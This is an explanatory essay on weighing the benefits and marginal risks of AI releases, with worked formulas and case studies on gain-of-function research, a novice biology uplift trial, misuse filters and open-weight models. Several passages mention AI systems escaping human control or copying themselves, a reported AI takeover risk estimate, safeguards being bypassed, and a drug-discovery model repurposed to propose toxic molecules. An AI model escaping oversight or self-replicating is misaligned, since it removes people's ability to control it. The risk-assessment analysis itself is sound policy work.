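On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a finding that illustrates the early steps in a chain of research. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. About 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida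 en ciertos virus* (2026). They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

The search is impressive, but the company does not yet know what the enzyme system does. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, notes that its usefulness in biology, if any, is unclear. Someone still has to work out its function, turn it into a tool, find a medical use and test that use in patients. Clancy's model of scientific progress assumes that an average discovery takes 20 years just to become a technology.

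Then a group from the University of Copenhagen said it already knew about the system. Perfil reports that the researchers had studied the same structures since 2022. They had shared their unpublished work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, one of the researchers, calls the result "essentially the same finding" in Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

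The argument was mostly about credit, which is separate from counterfactual benefit. Even if Claude found the system with no help, the Copenhagen group also had it, so the world gained only the time until that group would have published. That could be a few months or a few years, and it would be the same whether or not anyone had copied anything. Mestre's suspicion about human guidance matters for a different part of the formula. If experts steered the search, another laboratory that gives Claude only a vague instruction is less likely to get a comparable result.

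Even if Anthropic's account is correct, the finding supports internal use combined with sharing discoveries more directly than it supports wider access, because Anthropic's own staff ran the search and the company published the result. To use the finding to argue for wider access, the company would have to show that outside laboratories could make discoveries of this kind with access, and that without it they would make them later or not at all.

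### A precedent from virus research

Biologists have already had to judge disputed benefits one by one. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Supporters say it helps people prepare for pandemics, but critics fear it could start one. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to the minutes of its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016). The National Institutes of Health then commissioned an independent assessment of the risks and benefits from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, along with a separate ethical analysis, as NSABB's working group explained.

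*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) presented the results of the eight-month study, which compared each benefit with what alternative research could provide. The team collected every argument for and against from the published debate, contacted every author who had made one, and checked whether the argument held up. It also interviewed the scientists who do this research and people who develop drugs and vaccines or monitor outbreaks. Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) lists the goals of the benefit interviews separately from those of the risk interviews.

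The answers differed from one purpose to the next, sometimes for the same type of experiment.

| Modified virus | Purpose | Would other methods do? |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza that grows better in the laboratory | Producing enough effective vaccine | No, and nothing else could improve production in the near term |
| Influenza that resists a drug still in development | Developing the drug and getting it approved | No |
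| Influenza that resists a drug | Advising doctors on treatment and preparing for dangerous animal strains | Other methods also help |
| Animal influenza that infects, spreads or sickens more | Judging which strains might cause a pandemic | Other data contribute more, but these experiments help particularly when a virus first emerges |
| Coronaviruses that infect new hosts and cause worse disease | Creating laboratory animals whose illness resembles the human one | No |
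| Coronaviruses that cause worse disease | Guiding the design of new drugs and vaccines | Other methods also help |

Crediting all these benefits to gain-of-function research as a whole would have hidden the differences between them. Making bird flu viruses spread more easily was the only change to those viruses that increased the risk from accidents, and other data were already more useful for the same purpose. There was a much stronger case that the vaccine work was irreplaceable, so someone could reasonably support it and oppose the transmission experiments.

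The degree of a modification mattered too. Casagrande saw little need for viruses that grow beyond a certain concentration, and only growth well above that level would make laboratory accidents more dangerous. An AI capability can have a similar point of diminishing returns. A synthetic voice that sounds natural may meet nearly all of a patient's needs before it is accurate enough to fool the patient's bank.

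The assessment has limits as a model for AI companies. The assessors judged whether research was necessary but did not estimate how many lives each benefit would save, so their work covers the substitution part of the formula better than the rest. Much of their information came from researchers with an interest in continuing their own work, though checking the researchers' arguments against the literature would have reduced that problem. The assessors also had time because the government had paused funding. A company that plans to launch in six weeks has less time, but it can still collect the arguments on both sides, ask the people who made them for evidence, and record which benefits would remain under a narrower release.

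### Benefits nobody can foresee

This may seem biased against discovery, since nobody can write out the chain for a use nobody has thought of. Anthropic gives good examples in its enzyme announcement. Biologists found restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific places, in the immune systems of bacteria, and these enzymes later launched the biotechnology industry. A microbe from a hot spring in Yellowstone supplied the enzyme behind PCR, the DNA-copying method used in much of modern diagnostics. CRISPR began as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. As with OpenAI's early API, an assessor who wanted the benefits spelled out in advance would have missed most of them.

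The objection is right that the formula leaves something out. But those discoveries needed curious scientists who could study something strange and tell others about it, and several release options allow that. If research access reaches most of the people likely to find a surprising use, only the surprising uses they would fail to find count in favor of a wider release. The company can also widen access later, once someone finds a use that justifies it. People go without that use in the meantime, which can be a serious loss, but a company that publishes weights cannot recall them if it later discovers a surprising harm.

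The examples also include only successes. Nobody lists the odd enzymes that never proved useful, and Anthropic's agents set aside all but 20 of their 3,500 candidates. A fairer test would count how many past releases of similar capabilities led to an important unplanned use and how many led to an unplanned harm.

The objection still largely holds for general research tools, which many people use for different problems. For example, other teams went on to use the DNA model Evo 2 for work on Alzheimer's risk and livestock genetics. Vetting can also exclude the amateur or small laboratory that would have had the new idea. An app that swaps faces in videos is less likely to have unexpected uses, because it does one thing and most of its uses are easy to list.

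An assessor can handle the remaining uncertainty with a break-even analysis. If the benefits the company foresees equal a tenth of the expected harm, the unforeseen benefits would have to be worth nine times as much as the foreseen ones for the release to break even.

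## Estimating the harm the release would add

The assessor estimates harm by the same subtraction used for benefit, and the result is the marginal risk. A forger who already has good free software gains little from one more photo app, so the assessor should count only the forgeries that would not have happened without the app and those it makes more convincing.

### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The steps are adapted from threat modeling, in which computer security specialists list who might attack a system and how. The paper is about open weights, but the steps suit any release option. Its example, sexual images of real people made without consent, is close to the photo editor case in the earlier decision statement.

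1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Estimate the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. List the existing defenses. Social media companies can take pictures down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across sites. Little stops people from making the pictures, since the software runs on ordinary devices.
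4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune open image models to depict one particular person, and once somebody shares the result, people with no editing skill can use it. There were already real victims.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond. It was too late to stop the spread of models that ran on a phone or laptop, but sites could still remove versions tailored to this abuse.
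6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Perfect safeguards on future models would leave the old ones in circulation, and abusers could move to encrypted services.

The authors concluded that open models added considerable risk of this kind. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between them. Anyone who reuses that judgment has to check whether the assumptions still hold.

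Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left at least one step incomplete. An incomplete study can still be right, but showing that a model writes persuasive phishing emails doesn't show that more of them will get past spam filters.

To judge the extra risk of publishing weights, an assessor can compare it with offering the same model through an API, rather than with the world as it is, taking into account how often people get around the API's safeguards. The method covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse, so accidents, and models that their own developers can't control, need separate estimates.

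### Counting attempts as well as successes

The steps lead to a number if the assessor can fill in

M = (a₁ × q₁ − a₀ × q₀) × d,

where M is the marginal risk per year, a is the number of attempts, q is the share that succeed and d is the average damage from a success. The subscript 1 means with the release and 0 means without it.

Suppose customers can use an image editor to fake photographs of broken parcels and claim refunds. Without the editor, 2,000 people a year try this and half succeed, which makes 1,000 false refunds of $50 each. The editor raises the success rate to 60%. It also cuts the work from an evening to a minute, so 5,000 people try and 3,000 succeed. The editor adds 2,000 false refunds a year, worth $100,000. An assessor who considered only the higher success rate, and not the increase in attempts, would have estimated 200 additional refunds.

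### A trial with real laboratory work

Success rates are easier to measure than attempts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured success rates to examine one of the most serious fears about AI, that it could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

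The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made causes no known disease. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

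The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

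### What the null result covers

The trial found no significant difference in the main measure, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

It is better evidence against a very large effect, since a tenfold improvement at a typical task would be far outside the range. But for the full sequence of three tasks, the data are compatible with AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. An assessor should therefore use the whole range in the next calculation instead of writing "no effect".

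The result is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. These models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, mistakes a better model might not make. Other difficulties may persist even with better models. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Heavier users of AI also did no better at growing cells than lighter users. We can't tell from this trial how much each kind of difficulty would matter with a model from late 2026.

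Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Trained biologists might gain more than novices because they can spot a bad answer. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and a real attacker would. Because the researchers recruited and paid everyone, the trial measured q but couldn't measure a, the number of people who would try.

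A company that wants to cite a trial like this for a new model should rerun it with that model. If the company doesn't have time for eight weeks of laboratory work, it can at least measure progress through the early steps, where the AI group's lead was clearer than in the final results.

### When disclosure helps defenders more

A release can also lower the risk by helping defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publishing AI research, including code and trained models, is likely to help defenders more than attackers.

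Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use it and wouldn't have got the knowledge some other way. A well-funded state laboratory might have made the discovery by itself, while a petty criminal may not understand the paper. The people who gain most fall between these two, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who is in that zone depends on the form of the release. A new scientific idea is most useful to skilled teams, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. An assessor who considers only the most capable attackers will underestimate the harm, because those attackers need the least help.

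It also matters whether a good solution exists and how easily defenders can distribute it. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send out the fix as an automatic update. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

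Many misuses of AI are more like the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful in ordinary life and very hard to change. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls with it, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector.

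Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only security benefits, so their conclusion alone doesn't settle whether to publish. Even publishing software flaws looks less beneficial than it did in 2020. In an October 2026 test, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The research group Epoch AI includes the test in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

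When a company lists the steps by which a release would help defenders, it should include how long each step will take them. "Raising awareness" is a weak first step if defenders already know about the problem.

### "Others will release it anyway"

Developers often argue that holding back is pointless because somebody else will soon release the same thing. After OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to make this point. The argument can be correct, but if somebody else will soon release the same thing, the developer's own release adds less benefit as well as less harm.

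Suppose a capability would bring 100 units of benefit and 60 of harm if only one company offered it. The table shows what the same release adds when a rival's product is already available.

| Rival's product | Added benefit | Added harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Equivalent, and already supplies 90% of both | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Well guarded: supplies 90% of the benefit but only 20% of the harm | 10 | 48 | −38 |
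| Unguarded but hard to use: supplies 30% of the benefit and 90% of the harm | 70 | 6 | +64 |

An equivalent rival product reduces the benefit and the harm a release would add by the same proportion, so it can't turn a bad release into a good one. If the benefit were 60 and the harm 100, a rival that replaced 90% of each would change the net effect from −40 to −4. The verdict changes only if the rival replaces different shares of the benefit and the harm. In the third row, a release that would be worthwhile without the rival becomes harmful because honest customers already have a safer product. In the last row, the rival already gives criminals what they want but doesn't meet most honest customers' needs, so it replaces more of the harm than of the benefit. A company that cites a rival product to justify a release should estimate the two shares separately and discount the benefit as well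 as the harm.

If five companies each expect the other four to release a harmful product, each can calculate that its own release adds almost nothing, and all five go ahead. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should set aside what others are likely to publish and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

That is a good rule for a regulator or an industry body, which can bind the whole field. It is harder to accept for a single company whose rivals won't hold back, because following it might deprive people of something useful without preventing any harm. Such a company can calculate the risk twice, first assuming its rivals act as it expects and then assuming comparable developers also hold back. If the risk looks acceptable only under the first assumption, the company has a reason to seek an agreement with its rivals before it releases anything.

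### How soon substitutes arrive

"Anyway" also needs a date, because the time until an equivalent appears limits the added harm just as it limits the added benefit.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI found it was about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months for models from the first half of 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

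AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April 2026. Zhipu's new open model apparently had by September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged its abilities similarly strong to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI separately estimated a similar gap of six to seven months.

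None of these figures covers voice cloning or photo editing, so an assessor of those capabilities should test the best available substitute on the exact task. The lag is also usually measured from a closed model's release date. If the developer had kept the model in-house for some months first, rivals took longer to catch up than the measured lag.

### How quickly people adopt them

A substitute replaces a benefit only when people use it. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their three examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report says the models appeal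 to companies because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. An Airbnb assistant that runs on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

AISI's tests give an idea of the savings. A long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with either of two Claude models, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack.

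The chairmen were arguing for an American alternative, and three chosen companies aren't enough to show how fast businesses in general switch. They also report that much of the use is hard to track. But their report establishes that large companies will build a cheap substitute into everyday services, and that replacing one later can take months of work. A safer product released later may therefore win back only some users.

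Airbnb's choices are weak evidence about criminals, so an assessor has to estimate criminals' adoption separately. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions within days used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. That is one case, but it suggests that some attackers also adopt models quickly.

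The committees also say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, the substitute may exist partly because of the original release. A company that offers a capability through an API may be shortening the lag it cites in its defense, and it should count some of the copy's harm as a result of its release.

### A baseline that moves

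Marginal risk has another weakness when assessors use it repeatedly. Each release becomes part of the existing risk for the next one, so many small increases can pass without anyone judging the total.

Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds a year, and every company accepts a release if it adds no more than 10% to the current number. If each release adds the full 10%, the first brings the number to 1,100, the second to 1,210, and the tenth to about 2,594 (1,000 × 1.1^10). Each release stays within the limit, but a single release that caused the whole 159% increase would have been rejected. Rival companies can together cause this increase even if each makes only a few of the releases.

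The same thing can happen in experiments. Hong and colleagues compared novices who could use chatbots with novices who had only the internet. If researchers repeated the study every year and gave the control group the previous year's model, they might find a small difference each time, even if novices with AI were becoming much better at laboratory work than novices had been before AI existed.

An assessor can guard against this by keeping a second baseline fixed at a particular date and reporting the total increase since then next to the increase from the latest release. A company or regulator can also set a limit on the total. The developer whose release would cross that limit may feel unfairly treated, having added no more than anyone else. And if the earlier models are open-weight, refusing the latest release won't bring the risk back down. Assessors can use the latest increase to estimate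 how much harm one company can prevent by holding back, and the total to judge whether existing defenses can still cope. If they can't, the remedy may have to include stronger defenses or a rule for every developer.

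## Weighing benefit against harm

An assessor who has estimated the benefit and the marginal risk of each release option still has to choose one. Much of the choice is about restrictions, such as filters and identity checks.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that nearly every attempt to stop AI misuse also hinders some good uses. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and measure it with two ratios.

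Let H be the yearly harm from misuse without the restriction, and U the yearly value of legitimate use. The restriction removes a share m of the harm and a share u of the value. It prevents harm worth mH and costs use worth uU, so it does more good than harm if

mH > uU, that is, if (H/U) × (m/u) > 1.

H/U is the Value Ratio and m/u is the Targetedness Ratio. When their product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value of the use it blocks.

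Suppose a photo editor's honest uses are worth $1,000,000 a year and its abusive uses do $100,000 of harm, so misuse harm is a tenth of use value. A filter stops 80% of the misuse and 2% of the honest use. Its Targetedness Ratio is 80/2 = 40, and multiplying this by the harm-to-value ratio of 0.1 gives 4. The filter therefore prevents four times as much harm as the value it blocks, $80,000 against $20,000.

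In their prose, Anderljung and Hazell define the Targetedness Ratio as the percentage of use lost divided by the percentage of harm prevented, which would give a good filter a low score. Their equation instead divides harm prevented by use lost, and they later treat a high ratio as desirable, so assessors should use the equation.

The Value Ratio is the number of misuses per use multiplied by the average harm of a misuse relative to the average value of a use. If the editor handles a million edits a year and 10,000 of them are abusive, the filter blocks 8,000 abusive edits and 19,800 honest ones, so about 71% of the edits it blocks are honest. The filter is still worth having, because an abusive edit does about ten times as much harm as an honest edit does good. Anderljung and Hazell expect filters on image requests to flag many more honest requests than abusive ones, and they count this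 against such filters.

The share of requests a filter blocks is only a first guess at m and u, because a blocked customer may reword the request and lose ten seconds, and a blocked abuser may go to another website. If half the harm the filter seemed to prevent happens anyway with another tool, m falls from 80% to 40% and the product falls from 4 to 2.

When nobody knows the Value Ratio, the assessor can calculate the value at which the filter breaks even. With a Targetedness Ratio of 40, the filter breaks even if misuse does 1/40, or 2.5%, as much harm as use does good. Misuse must be much more harmful to justify a poor filter. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI detector that recognized 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A filter with those rates would have a Targetedness Ratio of about 2.9 and would be justified only if misuse did over a third as much harm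 as use did good.

A complete ban stops all misuse and all legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1, and it makes sense only if the capability does more harm than good. Anderljung and Hazell put DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from pictures of people, in this category. Invisible watermarks that identify a picture as AI-made are at the other extreme. They stop little misuse directly, but they barely affect honest users and help websites find fakes later.

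The product is useful for rejecting bad restrictions, and the net gain for choosing among good ones, because the restriction with the highest product doesn't always have the largest net gain. In the photo example, a second filter that stopped 40% of the misuse and 0.4% of the legitimate use would have a product of 10, but its net gain would be only $36,000, compared with $60,000 for the first filter.

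Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act after someone has used the tool, for example by taking down pictures or prosecuting offenders, because people then know more about how it was used. They support restricting the capability itself mainly when these later responses don't work well enough, the harm is large, or the restriction barely affects honest users. In their shorter article, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they add that even a fairly blunt restriction can be justified if the possible harm is severe.

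### One case under four rules

The tradeoff formula treats harm and benefit as amounts that can offset each other. Other decision rules don't, and a hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

A company has a model that designs molecules. Vetted laboratories already use it, and the company is considering opening it to everyone through an API. That would add $50 million a year in benefits and $10 million a year in everyday harm, such as new illegal drugs. It would also add some chance of a poisoning that kills 1,000 people. The company counts each death as a loss of $10 million, or $10 billion in all. Its best guess is that the added chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, but the experts it asked gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

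The fear behind the example is realistic. Anderljung and Hazell recount that in 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of a drug-discovery model, which then listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours on a 2015 laptop.

| Rule | Applied to the case | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected net benefit | $50m − $10m − ($10bn ÷ 1,000) = +$30m a year | Open the API |
| Break-even analysis | $40m ÷ $10bn = 1 in 250, which is inside the experts' range | Unsettled |
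| Risk threshold | The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the best guess is 1 in 1,000 | Keep it closed until the risk is lower |
| Some harms may not be traded | Tests show that the model gives the public real help with chemical weapons | Keep it closed, whatever the benefit |

**Expected net benefit** multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It suits frequent, moderate harms such as refund fraud, where the company soon finds out if its estimate was wrong. It's much less reliable for rare disasters. In this case the poisoning makes up half of the expected harm, but the company would learn little from experience about whether its estimate was right. The chance of ten years without a poisoning is 99% if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and still 90% if it is 1 in 100.

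The answer of +$30 million is also less exact than it looks, because the experts' range gives results from +$39 million to −$60 million. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a fuller model of this kind for open weights, with thirteen uncertain inputs. Each of the model's four release policies came out best under some values, and how often each did so depended strongly on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes cost-benefit analysis and similar techniques as largely untested for frontier AI.

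**Break-even analysis** avoids some of the false precision. The company doesn't have to know the risk of a poisoning, only whether it is above or below 1 in 250. If every expert had said 1 in 1,000 or less, the question would be settled. The method works best when only one number is unknown. With two unknowns, the break-even point for one depends on the other. If the poisoning would kill 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the break-even risk falls to 1 in 2,500.

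When the range includes the break-even point, the company can compare the costs of being wrong. If it keeps the API closed and the lowest estimate was right, people lose $39 million a year. If it opens the API and the highest estimate was right, they lose $60 million. That slightly favors waiting, although the company can close a hosted service again after opening it.

**A risk threshold** is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept, set before anyone estimates the risk of a particular release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) borrows the idea from industries such as aviation, where American guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours. Setting the limit early makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

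The invented company took its limit from British rules on transporting dangerous substances. Under those rules, the yearly risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until further steps would cost grossly more than they are worth. But the level is hard to justify. Koessler and colleagues cite Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations that are 100,000 times stricter for the same number of deaths.

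Some regulators set stricter limits for large accidents than the average number of deaths would require. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely. This is reasonable because rare disasters can overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that the same number of separate deaths would not.

Risk thresholds have their own weaknesses. A company that wants to launch has a reason to produce a low risk estimate, and there is so little data on AI disasters that it can often justify one. It can also split a risk into parts that each fall under the limit. American rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, but regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Once set, the limit also applies regardless of benefit, so it can block a lifesaving product just over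 it while allowing a trivial one just under it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

Under **the fourth rule**, some harms may not be traded for any amount of benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces such red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The rule fits cases where adding up gains seems like the wrong way to decide. For example, no number of satisfied customers would justify an app that makes sexual images of children.

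The rule is harder to apply to small probabilities. Almost any useful chemistry tool slightly raises the chance that someone will poison people. A company that refused every such increase could release almost nothing, and one that ignores increases below a certain size is using a risk threshold. The rule also doesn't settle cases where people would die either way, for example if keeping the model closed delays an antidote. It works better as a ban on something the company does, such as knowingly giving the public serious help with chemical weapons, because testers can check for that.

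A company can apply the rules in sequence. It first drops the options that cross a red line, then drops those above the risk threshold, and compares the rest by expected net benefit, using break-even analysis for any doubtful number. Looking for a better option often helps more than arguing about the rules. For example, if a safeguard cut the risk of a poisoning to 1 in 100,000 and cost $5 million a year in lost use, the net benefit would rise to about $35 million and the risk would be under the upper limit. The release could also respect the red line, provided tests showed that the safeguard stops the dangerous help.

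### Who gains and who is harmed

Comparing totals can also hide the fact that the people who are harmed gain nothing. Suppose a million customers each get $20 of value from a photo editor, and abusers use it to make fake nudes of 500 people, each of whom suffers harm worth $20,000. The editor passes because its $20 million of benefit exceeds the $10 million of harm, but the 500 people never agreed to the risk, and many of them may never have used the editor.

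In principle, charging each customer $10 would cover all the damage and still leave the customers better off. But the victims are compensated only if someone actually pays, and money may not repair this kind of harm anyway. An assessor can at least make the judgment explicit by working out how heavily the victims' losses would have to be weighted to change the decision. Here the threshold is two, so anyone who thinks that harm to people who gain nothing should count more than double has to reject the release.

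Safety rules in other industries protect such groups more directly. Koessler and colleagues mention stricter limits for American oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons, and some rules allow a risk only if the people exposed to it consent. Many regulators set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. An AI company could similarly estimate the risk to the most exposed group, such as girls at a school where classmates use the app, as well as to the average person.

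A release also changes which groups have a capability. In Commey's model, a release adds

q × e^(−λt)

to what a group can be expected to have at time t. Here q is how much the capability helps the group, and λ is how quickly its members would find a substitute if the company held back. Commey's example rates give skilled attackers an average wait of about 1.05 years and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. A year on, the release has added 39% of the full capability for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For casual abusers, who rarely look for substitutes, it has added nearly 100%.

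The rates are illustrative, but the comparison is useful because it separates skilled attackers from casual ones. The argument that criminals will get the tool anyway may hold for an organized gang but not for a teenager with a grudge. Even when defenders gain more capability than skilled attackers do, the harm from casual abuse can outweigh that advantage.

### Greenblatt's argument about open weights

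The four rules conflict sharply in a real argument about open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. After Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 gave such help, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Greenblatt estimates that releasing the weights of models at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than in a world with no such open models and good safeguards on closed ones.

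Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that the added chance of a similar pandemic is "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Multiplying the two gives about 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. The second explanation fits his remark that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the average.

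Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which makes the damage $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open weights would have to raise the world's output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models in closed form. He doubts that they do. If this were the whole calculation, he would consider the releases harmful.

But Greenblatt's main worry is that far more powerful AI systems will later escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects takeover and other AI risks together to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let outside researchers retrain a model and study its internal workings, which helps make later systems safer. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these effects would probably save more people than the biological attacks would kill.

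He doesn't calculate this gain, but it could be very small and still offset the harm. Twenty percent of about 8.2 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that total by about 0.006%. Anyone who accepts his estimate of the danger can therefore easily accept his conclusion.

This conclusion is sensitive to small changes in the estimated danger. If open weights instead raised the danger by 0.006%, by helping more people build powerful AI, the expected deaths would double. Greenblatt acknowledges that effect but thinks it is probably smaller. Nobody can measure changes of that size in either direction, so the answer depends on a judgment about whether open weights raise or lower the danger.

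Greenblatt would not advocate release. He calls it "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and he thinks advocates have better uses for their time. He also considers it an aggressive act for one company to impose this harm on everybody, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, made the decision. This objection concerns who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it, and it holds even if the benefits outweigh the harm overall. Still, he advises people who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against such releases.

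The other rules are less favorable to release. Even a 0.1% added annual chance of a pandemic that kills millions is ten times the level that is unacceptable for 1,000 deaths under the British transport rules. A red line against helping the public make biological weapons would forbid the release outright.

A narrower option is for companies to give safety researchers better access to closed models. Greenblatt says the benefits of open weights would then be substantially lower. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits that researcher access would mostly not provide, such as wider adoption and a broader spread of power. Those are real gains, but they are not the main basis for Greenblatt's argument.

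He also set limits on the argument. He expected open weights to become harmful once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or copy themselves and survive on their own. Anyone who cites his post to support a new release should first check whether the model can do either. He also thought it unacceptable for a company to release open weights without testing for biological risk and making serious efforts to reduce it, such as filtering virology out of the training data.

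### Which inputs drive the result

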